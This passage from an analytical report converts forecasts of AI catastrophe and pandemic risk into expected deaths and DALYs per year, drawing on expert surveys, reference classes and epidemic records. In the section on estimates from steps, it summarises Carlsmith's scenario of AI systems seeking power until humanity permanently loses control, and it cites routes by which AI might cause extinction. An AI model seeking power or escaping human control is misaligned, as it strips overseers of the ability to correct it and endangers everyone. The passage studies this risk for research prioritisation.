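The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about AI catastrophe, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). As in the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panelists gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

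| Median probability | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026, slow progress | Experts, 2026, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | not reported | not reported |

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert thought a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction, and the median superforecaster thought it was nearly six times as likely. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. An analyst who multiplied the experts' 12% probability of the smaller disaster by a death toll of 8 billion would greatly overstate the expected deaths.

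To use the 2026 forecasts, an analyst also has to decide how likely rapid progress is. If the chance is 25%, and progress is otherwise slow, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the chance is 75%, it is 8%. (This treats each median as if it were one person's forecast, so it is only approximate.)

Recent progress favours giving the rapid scenario more weight. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the surveyed experts expected AI to succeed 80% of the time, by the end of 2026, on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The experts and superforecasters also expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier.

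The 2026 figures do not show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the panel has different members and gave no forecast that covered both scenarios. The forecasts may also include deaths that an analyst would count under other risks. Some experts reasoned that AI is becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, so their figures probably include deaths from some pandemics and wars.

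Lower thresholds produce much higher probabilities. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Prioritizing risks from AI* asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk, and for 18 of them the experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. But an outcome could count as a catastrophe if it involved a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or severe harm to civilisation that is hard to measure, so multiplying those percentages by billions of deaths would overstate the expected burden.

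In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics therefore thought mass death was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe. A burden estimate that counts only existential catastrophes would miss most of the deaths the sceptics expected.

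According to Growiec and Prettner, in March 2026 users of Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can submit forecasts, gave a mean probability of 5% that humans would go extinct, or nearly so, by 2100. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that, the same as the median forecast of the tournament's AI experts.

### Estimates from steps and precedents

Some researchers divide the question into smaller ones. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

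1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe versions that still look attractive: 40%.
4. Some of the systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity has lost power permanently: 40%.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

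Multiplying the six estimates gives 5%. If each of the first five were ten percentage points higher, the answer would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the inputs are still judgements, and they go out of date. For example, someone who is now certain of the first step would get 7.9% with the other five unchanged. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

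Another method takes as a first guess how often an outcome occurred in a group of similar past events, called a reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several reference classes for AI smarter than people. One is the arrival of a newly dominant species, such as humans. On average, the examples imply a 6.7% chance that such an arrival wipes out another species. Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovae, imply only 0.005% over 50 years. Choosing one of these classes over the other changes the estimate by a factor of more than a thousand.

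Past inventions that seemed dangerous form a third class. None of them has caused human extinction, but a short record of survival cannot prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff handles this with a standard statistical rule, which starts as if half an extinction and half a survival had already occurred. After n dangerous inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

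The estimated probability of catastrophe depends on how many past inventions the analyst regards as having been dangerous. It is 5% with 9 such inventions and 0.5% with 99. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges.

The reference classes give a probability of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. They also suggest that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources people now control. Freitas-Groff puts the risk of existential catastrophe somewhere between the two ranges. He describes the work as rough, and at least one entry must be wrong, because the average given for AI's future share of the economy (30.5%) is below the lowest estimate in the group (34.3%). The most useful result is that precedents support neither a negligible risk nor a better-than-even chance of extinction.

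In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and colleagues at the research institute RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but that they couldn't rule it out. They did not estimate a probability, but their analysis supports using a lower figure for extinction than for disasters that leave survivors.

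### Individual judgements and the 2026 debate

The best-known individual estimate is probably from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI. Growiec and Prettner describe these as probabilities of extinction, but existential catastrophe is a wider category. Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that it can include permanent disempowerment or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Ord's figure also predates the AI systems that people now worry about.

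In September 2026 such estimates reached a far larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

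Many of the numbers in the debate were not new. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. It also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which might mean anything from a severe recession to extinction. Growiec and Prettner list a much lower estimate from Yann LeCun, below 0.01%.

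Hubinger's estimate is the most useful of the September figures because it specifies both an outcome and a period. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown, so it has to be combined with other estimates to give an overall figure. For example, if there were a 50% chance of no regulation or slowdown, and the risk were 10% otherwise, the overall figure would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. Irving's 50% cannot be converted into an annual figure.

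These people know the technology well, but news outlets favor the most alarming statements, and researchers who think the risk is 0.1% seldom make headlines. The debate is better evidence that some people at the leading companies are seriously concerned than of what a typical employee there believes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered three months before the debate began, so its medians do not reflect any later changes of mind.

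### Changing the period

Analysts often need to compare a forecast for 2050 with one for 2100. If the annual hazard is constant, the conversion is

new probability = 1 − (1 − old probability)^(new years / old years)

If the hazard is constant, Hubinger's 10% over a decade becomes 1 − 0.9^7.4 = 54% over the 74 years to 2100. But someone who gives 10% for the next decade may think this is the dangerous period, and people who get through it will have learned to control AI. In that case, the probability by 2100 could be only slightly above 10%.

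The panel's forecasts suggest that the hazard falls over time. With rapid progress, the experts gave 5% by 2050. A constant hazard would imply about 14% by 2100, but they gave 10%. Where forecasters have stated a figure for the period of interest, it is better to use that than to convert a figure for a different period.

### Combining forecasts that disagree

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 2.2%. The median is 0.1%, and so is the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five numbers). If extinction would cause a loss of 400 billion DALYs, the expected loss is 8.9 billion DALYs using the arithmetic mean and 0.4 billion using either of the other two. The next table shows how each average changes when one forecaster revises their estimate.

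| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest rises from 10% to 50% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Lowest falls from 0.001% to 0.0000001% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.016% |

The highest forecast accounts for 90% of the original arithmetic mean, and the lowest has almost no effect on it. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low forecasts. A single forecast of zero would make it zero, regardless of the other four. Freitas-Groff avoids this by replacing zeros with the next-lowest value.

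Formally, expected burden is calculated using the arithmetic mean of the forecasts. If the analyst thinks each of the five forecasters has a one-in-five chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is one fifth of each forecast, added together. The forecaster who said 10% contributes 2 percentage points even if the other four are certain that no catastrophe will happen. Defenders of the mean therefore don't object when a few high forecasts dominate the result. Anyone who uses 0.1% instead in effect gives the highest forecaster at most a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right, and should explain why.

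Critics can reply that giving every answer equal weight also needs justification. Some survey respondents know little about the subject, and some may write 50% to mean that they have no idea. These errors don't cancel out when probabilities are small, because someone whose considered view is 1% overstates it by 49 points if they write 50%, but can understate it by at most one point. If 95% of respondents give 1% and the other 5% carelessly write 50%, the mean is 3.45%, more than three times what nearly everybody believes, while the median is still 1%.

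In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean of 16.2% was more than three times the median. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers reached 70%, so the highest 5% of respondents must have contributed at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean. The survey cannot show whether those respondents had good reasons for their answers, so it cannot settle whether their effect on the mean is an error. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields, but that large framing effects are a reason to trust the aggregate less here.

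Expected burden should be calculated from the mean forecast, weighted by how much each forecaster knows and how carefully they answered. For the 22 people in the institute's project, giving equal weight to the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% and the other group's 20% produces a mean of 10.1%. An analyst who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right gets 2.1%, which is 17 times the sceptics' own figure. The geometric mean of the two forecasts is 1.5%. Publishing the median alongside the mean shows readers how much the mean depends on a minority of forecasters.

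### Low, middle and high inputs

The inputs below separate mass death from extinction and exclude every figure that includes disempowerment. Most are medians, because tournaments and panels usually publish those, and the means would probably be higher. The 6% is an assumption that gives slow and rapid progress equal weight. The high figure for extinction is one person's lower bound for a single decade, used here for the whole period to 2100. Extinction also counts as killing more than 10% of humanity, so adding the two rows would count it twice.

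| AI outcome by 2100 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2% (2026 expert panel, slow progress) | 6% (average of low and high) | 10% (2026 expert panel, rapid progress) |
| Human extinction | 0.4% (2022 tournament, superforecasters) | 3% (2022 tournament, AI experts; Metaculus, 2026) | 10% (Hubinger, 2026) |

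## Converting a probability into deaths and DALYs per year

A forecast such as a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2100 cannot be compared directly with the burden of heart disease, which is measured in DALYs per year. To make the two comparable, an analyst converts the probability over the whole period into an annual probability, then into expected deaths, and then into years of life lost.

### From a probability to expected deaths

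Let P be the probability that the event happens within T years, and h the annual hazard. If the hazard is the same every year, people get through any one year with probability 1 − h, and through all T years with probability (1 − h)^T. That has to equal 1 − P, so

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 5% risk over 100 years gives h = 1 − 0.95^0.01 = 0.0513%, or about 1 in 1,950.

Dividing P by T gives almost the same result, 0.05%. The gap widens as the probability rises. For a 50% risk over a century, the formula gives 0.69% and division gives 0.5%; for a 90% risk, they give 2.3% and 0.9%. Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. The hazard h is the risk in a year that people have already reached, so it is the figure to use for this year's entry on a list. P/T is the average annual risk over the whole century, calculated from its start, and it is lower because people may not survive to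 the later years. For a century risk of 10% or less, the two differ by about 5% at most.

The next step is

Expected deaths per year = h × population × share of people who die

Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the UN's projected population for July 2026 as 8.30 billion. If the event kills everyone, the expected toll is 0.000513 × 8.30 billion × 1 = 4.26 million deaths a year. That is 7% of all deaths in 2023, and close to the 4.34 million that *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* attributes to respiratory infections and tuberculosis combined.

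### How many years each death costs

Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, explain that a YLL calculation can take life expectancies from a standard table or from the country under study. GBD uses a standard table, so an estimate of YLLs from a catastrophe needs to use the same table to be comparable with GBD figures.

IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table* draws only on places with more than 5 million people. In this table, life expectancy is about 89 years at birth, with about 59 years remaining at age 30 and 21 at age 70. The calculation below applies the table to the UN's five-year age groups, using the life expectancy at the middle of each group, and then merges the groups into wider bands.

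| Age in 2026 | People (billions) | Average years left | Years lost if all die (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 2.67 | 79.0 | 210 |
| 20–39 | 2.43 | 59.3 | 144 |
| 40–59 | 1.94 | 40.2 | 78 |
| 60–79 | 1.09 | 22.8 | 25 |
| 80 and over | 0.17 | 10.0 | 2 |
| Everyone | 8.30 | 55.3 | 459 |

Human extinction would cause about 459 billion DALYs, or 55.3 per person, compared with 30.1 for an ordinary death in 2023. The number per death is higher because extinction would kill everyone, including the almost one third of people who are under 20. The average person alive in 2026 is 34 years old, while the GBD collaborators calculate that the average person who died in 2023 was 63.4. The age gap is 29 years but the gap in years lost is only 25, because in old age remaining life expectancy falls by less than a year with each birthday.

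*Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness* (Grilo 2024) takes a shortcut, multiplying expected epidemic deaths by 42.4 DALYs, the disease burden per death in 2021. That ratio includes the ill health of people who did not die, such as those with back pain or depression, so it doesn't really measure the DALYs lost per death. It happens to fall between the figures for an ordinary death and for a death in an event that kills all ages alike. Using it for extinction would understate the loss by almost a quarter.

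YLLs from a catastrophe can be compared with YLLs from other causes only if both are calculated from the same life table. The average of 55 years lost per death comes from the standard table, which implies lifespans that few people will reach. Actual life expectancy at birth is about 16 years below the standard. Using actual death rates would probably cut the average by around ten years, but it would also reduce the YLLs from heart disease and every other cause.

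Both sides must also treat future years in the same way. The 55.3 years are undiscounted, like the current GBD figures. They don't match older DALY estimates, which, as Turner and colleagues note, discounted later years and gave different weights to different ages. (How much discounting would change the answer is a separate choice.)

### A baseline estimate

Multiplying expected deaths by years lost per death gives

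0.000513 × 8.30 billion × 55.3 = 236 million DALYs a year

A 5% risk of extinction over a century therefore has a larger expected burden than ischaemic heart disease, which causes 193 million DALYs a year. The expected burden of the extinction risk equals 8.4% of the world's total disease burden. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis cause slightly more deaths than the 4.26 million expected each year from this risk, but a third fewer years of lost life, because more of the people they kill are old.

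The population and life expectancy figures affect the result much less than the probability does. Rounding them to 8.2 billion people and 55 years each gives 231 million DALYs, while a cruder estimate of 8 billion people and 50 years each gives 205 million. The lower figure is still above the central estimate for heart disease but within its uncertainty interval of 176 to 209 million. Lowering the probability from 5% to 1% cuts the result by four fifths.

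The baseline is an estimate for 2026 and would change with the population even if the hazard stayed the same. UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that the world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The same hazard would then produce 24% more expected deaths. However, an older population would have fewer years left per person. If the average had fallen to 50 years, extinction would cause the loss of 515 billion DALYs, only 12% more than it would today.

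### Running the calculation backwards

Because the probability is so uncertain, it can be more useful to calculate how high it would have to be for extinction to match the burden of a known disease. This break-even hazard is the disease's annual DALYs divided by 459 billion. The table uses the 2023 totals from *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*.

| Cause | DALYs in 2023 (millions) | Break-even annual hazard | Same hazard over the 74 years to 2100 | Same hazard over 100 years |
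|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 90.2 | 0.020% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Stroke | 157 | 0.034% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 | 0.042% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| All causes | 2,800 | 0.61% | 36% | 46% |

A reader of this table only needs to judge whether the probability of extinction is above or below a threshold. For example, someone who is sure the risk this century is above 2% can rank it above diabetes without deciding whether it is 3% or 30%. Ranking it above all disease combined requires believing that the risk is nearly 50% over a century.

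In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast was a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, which converts to almost exactly as many DALYs per year as heart disease causes. The superforecasters' 0.4% converts to about 25 million DALYs a year, a little over a quarter of the burden of diabetes.

The uncertainty in GBD's estimates has little effect on these thresholds. Across its interval for diabetes, the break-even hazard ranges from 0.016% to 0.023%, while serious forecasters' probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The share of people who die has a much larger effect. If the event would kill only a tenth of humanity, in the same proportion at every age, every break-even hazard is ten times higher. The annual hazard would then have to be 0.42%, or a 34% chance over a century, to match the burden of heart disease.

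### When the danger falls in a few years

The baseline spreads the risk evenly over a century, but a forecaster may expect most of it to fall in a short dangerous period.

If the whole 5% risk falls in the fifteen years from 2030 to 2044, the annual hazard is 1 − 0.95^(1/15) = 0.34% in those years and zero in every other year. A second scenario puts half the risk in just three of those years, 2034 to 2036. All entries below assume a 5% risk over the century and a population held at its 2026 level.

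| Entry | Probability per year | Expected deaths (millions) | Expected DALYs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over 100 years | 0.05% | 4.2 | 230 |
| A year from 2030 to 2044, if the risk is even | 0.34% | 28 | 1,570 |
| A year from 2034 to 2036, if they carry half the risk | 0.84% | 70 | 3,860 |

In 2026, this risk would rank below every disease on the list. In an average year from 2030 to 2044, its burden would be eight times that of heart disease, and in the peak years it would exceed the burden of all the world's diseases combined.

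The length of the period also matters when an analyst reports only an average. Over the 20 years from 2026 to 2045, the same beliefs give an average of 0.25% and 1.15 billion DALYs a year. This is five times the average over a century, because the century includes 80 more years with no danger. A ranked list therefore needs to show the period each entry covers.

For setting research priorities, the relevant years are those in which the research could make a difference. A funder that relied on the 2026 entry would spend nothing, repeating the mistake of ignoring coronaviruses before 2020. A project that starts in 2027 and takes ten years to produce anything useful would be too late for the start of the danger. If the risk is spread evenly over the fifteen years and people survive the first seven, a 2.7% risk remains for the project to reduce.

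Forecasts for several dates allow a rough estimate of how the hazard changes. If the probability is P₁ by the first date and P₂ by the second, the annual hazard between them is

h = 1 − [(1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)]^(1/years between the dates)

The 2026 expert panel's rapid-progress forecasts of 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 imply a hazard of about 0.21% a year until 2050, and 1 − (0.90/0.95)^(1/50) = 0.11% a year afterwards. Forecasts for only two dates are not enough to detect a sharp peak in the hazard, because a forecaster who expected all of the risk before 2050 to fall within three years could have given the same answers.

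### Other causes of death

Most people alive today will die of other causes before 2126. At the baseline hazard, a person with 55 years left has about a 2.8% chance of dying in the catastrophe, rather than 5%. The annual calculation is still correct because it counts everyone alive in a given year, and by late in the century most of them will have been born after 2026. With a constant hazard and GBD's standard lifespans, people alive today account for only about a third of the DALYs expected over the century, so multiplying the baseline by 100 overstates the burden on them.

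Adding the probabilities of separate extinction risks overstates the total, because people can go extinct only once. If AI and some other threat each had a 50% chance of ending humanity in a century when considered alone, the chance that one of them did so would be 75%, not 100%. Converting each probability to an annual hazard and adding the hazards avoids this error. Here each hazard is 0.69%, and their sum of about 1.4% a year gives 75% over the century. With two risks of 5% each, the correct total is 9.75%, so simple addition is only slightly off at 10%.

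This correction applies only to probabilities that ignore the other threats. Someone who puts 5% on "AI causes human extinction by 2100" has presumably already allowed for the chance that a war or a pandemic causes it first. Such forecasts for different causes describe mutually exclusive outcomes, so an analyst can add the probabilities directly.

A smaller overlap arises in the year of the event. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so if everyone died in 2026, about 0.7% of them would have died that year anyway. Subtracting those deaths would change the result far less than any other choice described here.

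### Disasters that leave survivors

Extinction has one possible death toll, but a disaster that kills "more than 10% of humanity" might kill 11% or 99%. For events like this, the single share of people who die has to give way to a severity distribution, which is a list of possible tolls and the hazard of each. The general formula is

Expected deaths per year = population × (h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ + h₃s₃ + …)

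where s₁ is the share of people who die in the first kind of event and h₁ is the annual hazard of that event. The categories must not overlap, so the analyst has to subtract extinction from any forecast for "more than 10%" before giving it a line of its own.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 3% for extinction and 12% for the wider category, which leaves roughly 9% for disasters with survivors. The expected burden depends heavily on how many people those disasters kill. If they kill 10% of people, the total for both kinds of event is about 258 million DALYs a year. If they kill half, it is 495 million, and if they kill 90%, it is 733 million. Under the same forecasts, AI's expected burden could therefore be anywhere from about 1.3 times to nearly four times that of heart disease. The tournament's figures cannot narrow this range, because respondents gave no probabilities for death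 tolls between a tenth of humanity and almost everyone.

Without forecasts for the middle of the range, an analyst has to assume how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. In every column of the next table, a disaster that kills 0.1% of people has an annual hazard of 1%. The columns differ in how much rarer a disaster becomes each time its toll grows tenfold. The entries are expected deaths per year.

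| Share of people who die | 5 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 20 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83,000 | 83,000 | 83,000 |
| 1% | 166,000 | 83,000 | 42,000 |
| 10% | 332,000 | 83,000 | 21,000 |
| 100% | 664,000 | 83,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,245,000 | 332,000 | 156,000 |

If a tenfold increase in the toll makes the disaster exactly ten times rarer, every row contributes the same number of expected deaths. When large disasters are more common than that, the worst case contributes the most, and extinction accounts for more than half of the total in the first column. When they are rarer, most expected deaths come from the smaller events. Past disasters are mostly small, so the record may fit all three columns about equally well. Choosing between the columns is then a matter of judgement, although the choice changes the total by a factor of eight.

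Grilo divides 160 million epidemic deaths since 1500 by the 808 billion person-years lived over the same period, which avoids having to choose a hazard and a death toll. The result is a death rate of 0.0198% a year, or 1.61 million deaths a year in a population of 8.12 billion. This is a legitimate way to average over severities, because the record contains epidemics of many sizes in the proportions in which they occurred, but it gives no weight to epidemics larger than any in the record.

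An analyst can use a single toll if it is the mean rather than the most likely toll. If nine out of ten disasters would kill 10% of people and the tenth would kill everyone, the most likely toll is 10% but the mean is 19%. Using the most likely toll would miss almost half of the expected deaths.

The years lost per death also vary with the victims' ages. Extinction would kill people of all ages, but a war might kill mostly young adults and a disease mostly the old. By the GBD standard, victims aged 20 to 39 lose an average of 59 years each, while those aged 60 to 79 lose 23. Two disasters with the same death toll could therefore differ by a factor of 2.6 in DALYs.

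Survivors add YLDs, but probably not many compared with the DALYs from deaths. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity and left another tenth ill for five years with a disability weight of 0.3, the illness would add 1.2 billion DALYs to the 46 billion from deaths, or less than 3%. Later deaths from hunger or the collapse of medical care could add far more, and should be listed separately in the severity distribution.

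### A toll that no year will have

The baseline's 4.26 million deaths per year is an expected value, and no actual year will have that death toll. The catastrophe has a 99.95% chance of killing nobody in any given year, a 99.5% chance over a ten-year research programme and a 95% chance over the century.

Ranking this risk beside heart disease treats expected deaths like certain ones, as Jones's model does. Health economists make a similar assumption about individual patients, which Turner and colleagues call risk neutrality with respect to life years. It means that a person is indifferent between one extra year for certain and a coin toss for two years or none. Turner and colleagues describe this assumption as restrictive. A newer method, the Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness framework, drops it and adjusts the value of health gains for people's attitudes to risk.

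That adjustment concerns the gambles people would take with their own health, so it would not settle whether extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years. An analyst can at least report the probability and the loss beside the expected annual burden. The baseline entry would then show a 5% chance over 100 years, a loss of 459 billion DALYs if the catastrophe happens, and an expected burden of 236 million DALYs a year.

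## Worked estimates for pandemics and biological weapons

Pandemics are a better test of the method than AI, because estimates can be checked against past pandemics but there have been no AI catastrophes. Historians have documented hundreds of epidemics, and several research groups have used that record to estimate expected deaths per year. Biological weapons are an intermediate case, because armies and terrorists have used them but no attack has killed millions. Estimates for the worst attacks therefore rest on judgement, as they do for AI.

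### Averages and tails in the historical record

The simplest method divides past deaths by past exposure. Grilo applied it to the record since 1500 and estimated 1.61 million epidemic deaths a year, or 68.2 million DALYs, about three quarters of the burden of diabetes. The calculation assumes that people today are as likely to die in an epidemic as the average person since 1500. Most of those people had no antibiotics and few vaccines, but also no air travel to spread infections.

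Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled the dataset behind most of Grilo's figure to study how often the most severe epidemics strike. They analysed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, excluding later ones because vaccines and better treatments changed their course. Where they knew the death toll, they calculated the epidemic's intensity, defined as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, the most intense in the record, killed 5.7 people per 1,000 per year.

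The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, but the mix of mild and severe ones fitted a single curve. At the severe end the curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in intensity makes an epidemic rarer by the same factor. Marani and colleagues put the exponent at 0.71, which makes the factor 10^0.71, or about 5. An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore about a fifth as likely and contributes about twice as many expected deaths, so expected deaths would be infinite if the curve continued forever.

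An analyst who uses such a curve has to choose the largest death toll it allows. The results for 2000 to 2019 imply about 0.7 epidemics a year. If each lasted a year and none could kill more than 1% of humanity, the fitted curve would give about 0.4 million expected deaths a year. Raising the limit to 10% gives 0.9 million, and raising it to 100% gives 1.7 million. The 1918 pandemic killed less than 2% of the world's population, so most of the 1.7 million comes from epidemics larger than any in the data.

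In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimated that one would occur on average at least once every 12,000 years. At that rate, these events alone would add about 350,000 expected deaths a year. But such a pandemic would be nearly 100 times as intense as the 1918 pandemic, and there are no data to test whether the power law still holds at that intensity.

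The estimates also depend on how often new diseases appear. Marani and colleagues calculate that the average time between pandemics as intense as that of 1918 was 91 years when that pandemic struck, but is 400 years today, because fewer epidemics began between 2000 and 2019. If the rate of new diseases tripled, as they think it might within decades, the average would fall to 127 years.

Their best-known result, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime, is for a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 was. That is their guess at how intense COVID-19 would have been without lockdowns and other restrictions. For COVID-19's actual intensity, their recurrence time is 59 years, which implies a chance of 1 − (58/59)^100 = 82% over the 100-year lifetime they assume.

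### Estimates from simulated pandemics

Insurers also have few extreme events to learn from when they price cover for floods and earthquakes. They use an exceedance probability function, which gives the annual probability of an event at least as bad as any chosen level. The area under the function's curve is the expected annual loss.

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, built such a curve by simulating the next year 100,000 times. In their simulations, a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 35 million people has an annual probability of 2%, and one that kills at least 68 million has a probability of 1%. The 1% chance of a toll between the two therefore contributes roughly 0.01 × 51.5 million (the midpoint) = 515,000 expected deaths a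 year. The whole curve gives 2.5 million expected deaths a year, 1.6 million from influenza and 0.9 million from coronaviruses. Pandemics that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of the simulated events and cause 68% of the deaths.

In *Pandemic risk*, an earlier paper that covered only influenza, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) fitted a curve to past pandemics and insurance models and estimated 720,000 expected deaths a year, about 95% of them from severe pandemics. They put the annual loss at $500 billion, or 0.6% of global income, compared with an average of about $80 billion in previous studies that counted only lost income. They deliberately kept their assumptions low. For 1918, they started from a toll of 20 million deaths, although India alone lost 14 million people and had only 18% of the world's population.

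Madhav and colleagues break down their estimated deaths by age, so we can convert them into DALYs with the GBD life table, which gives 109 million DALYs a year, or 44.5 per death. This report's table applies the same average to Fan and colleagues' estimated deaths.

| Estimate | Coverage | Expected deaths a year (millions) | Expected DALYs a year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza pandemics | 0.72 | 32 |
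| Grilo | Recorded epidemics since 1500 | 1.61 | 68 |
| Madhav and colleagues | Influenza and coronavirus pandemics | 2.5 | 109 |

The estimates cover different diseases, but that explains only part of the gap. For influenza alone, the figure from Madhav and colleagues is still more than twice the older one from Fan and colleagues. Fan and colleagues assumed that a 1918-type pandemic would kill 21 to 33 million people and occur once every 100 to 200 years. In the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, respiratory pandemics kill that many people once every 35 to 50 years. Grilo's average falls between the two because it includes diseases other than influenza but no pandemic worse than those in the historical record.

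*Global health 2050*, a report from the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health, adopts the estimate of 2.5 million deaths and notes that HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria together cause about as many. Madhav and colleagues prepared the estimate for the commission, so the report's use of it is not independent support.

*When models and reality clash* (2024), from REPPARE, a research project at the University of Leeds, objects to this figure on the grounds that much of the average comes from respiratory pandemics that kill hundreds of millions of people, and none has occurred in recorded history. This objection is weak on its own, because a few centuries of records would often miss an event that happens once in 500 years.

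REPPARE has a better argument about medicine. Most deaths in 1918 probably came from bacterial infections that followed the influenza, and doctors can now treat those with antibiotics. Madhav and colleagues say their simulations account for medical technology and vaccination, but part of the model is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how much it lowers the historical death rates. If modern care halved the influenza deaths, the total would fall from 2.5 million to 1.7 million.

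The victims' ages matter even more for DALYs. REPPARE thinks the simulated victims are too young, since COVID-19 mostly killed old people. In the simulations, people aged 20 to 39 account for the most deaths of any age group, at 710,000 a year. (REPPARE mistakenly calls this the highest death rate. The rate among people over 80 is five times as high.) If all the victims were aged 60 to 79, the same number of deaths would amount to 56 million DALYs instead of 109 million, and pandemics would rank well below diabetes instead of above it.

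An estimate like this can easily go wrong if the probability and the death toll refer to different events. pstblog's *Potential Additions to the Global Burden of Disease Study* (2016), an early amateur attempt to add pandemics to the GBD list, multiplied a 3% annual chance by 62 million deaths and 49.6 years per death to get 92 million DALYs a year. But the 3% counts all three influenza pandemics between 1918 and 1968, while 62 million is the toll of a repeat of 1918, by far the worst of them. REPPARE quotes at most 3.9 million deaths for a repeat of 1957. With a 1% annual chance of 62 million deaths and a 2% annual chance of about 4 million, the expected toll is 0.7 million deaths and 35 million DALYs a year, close to the result for Fan and colleagues.

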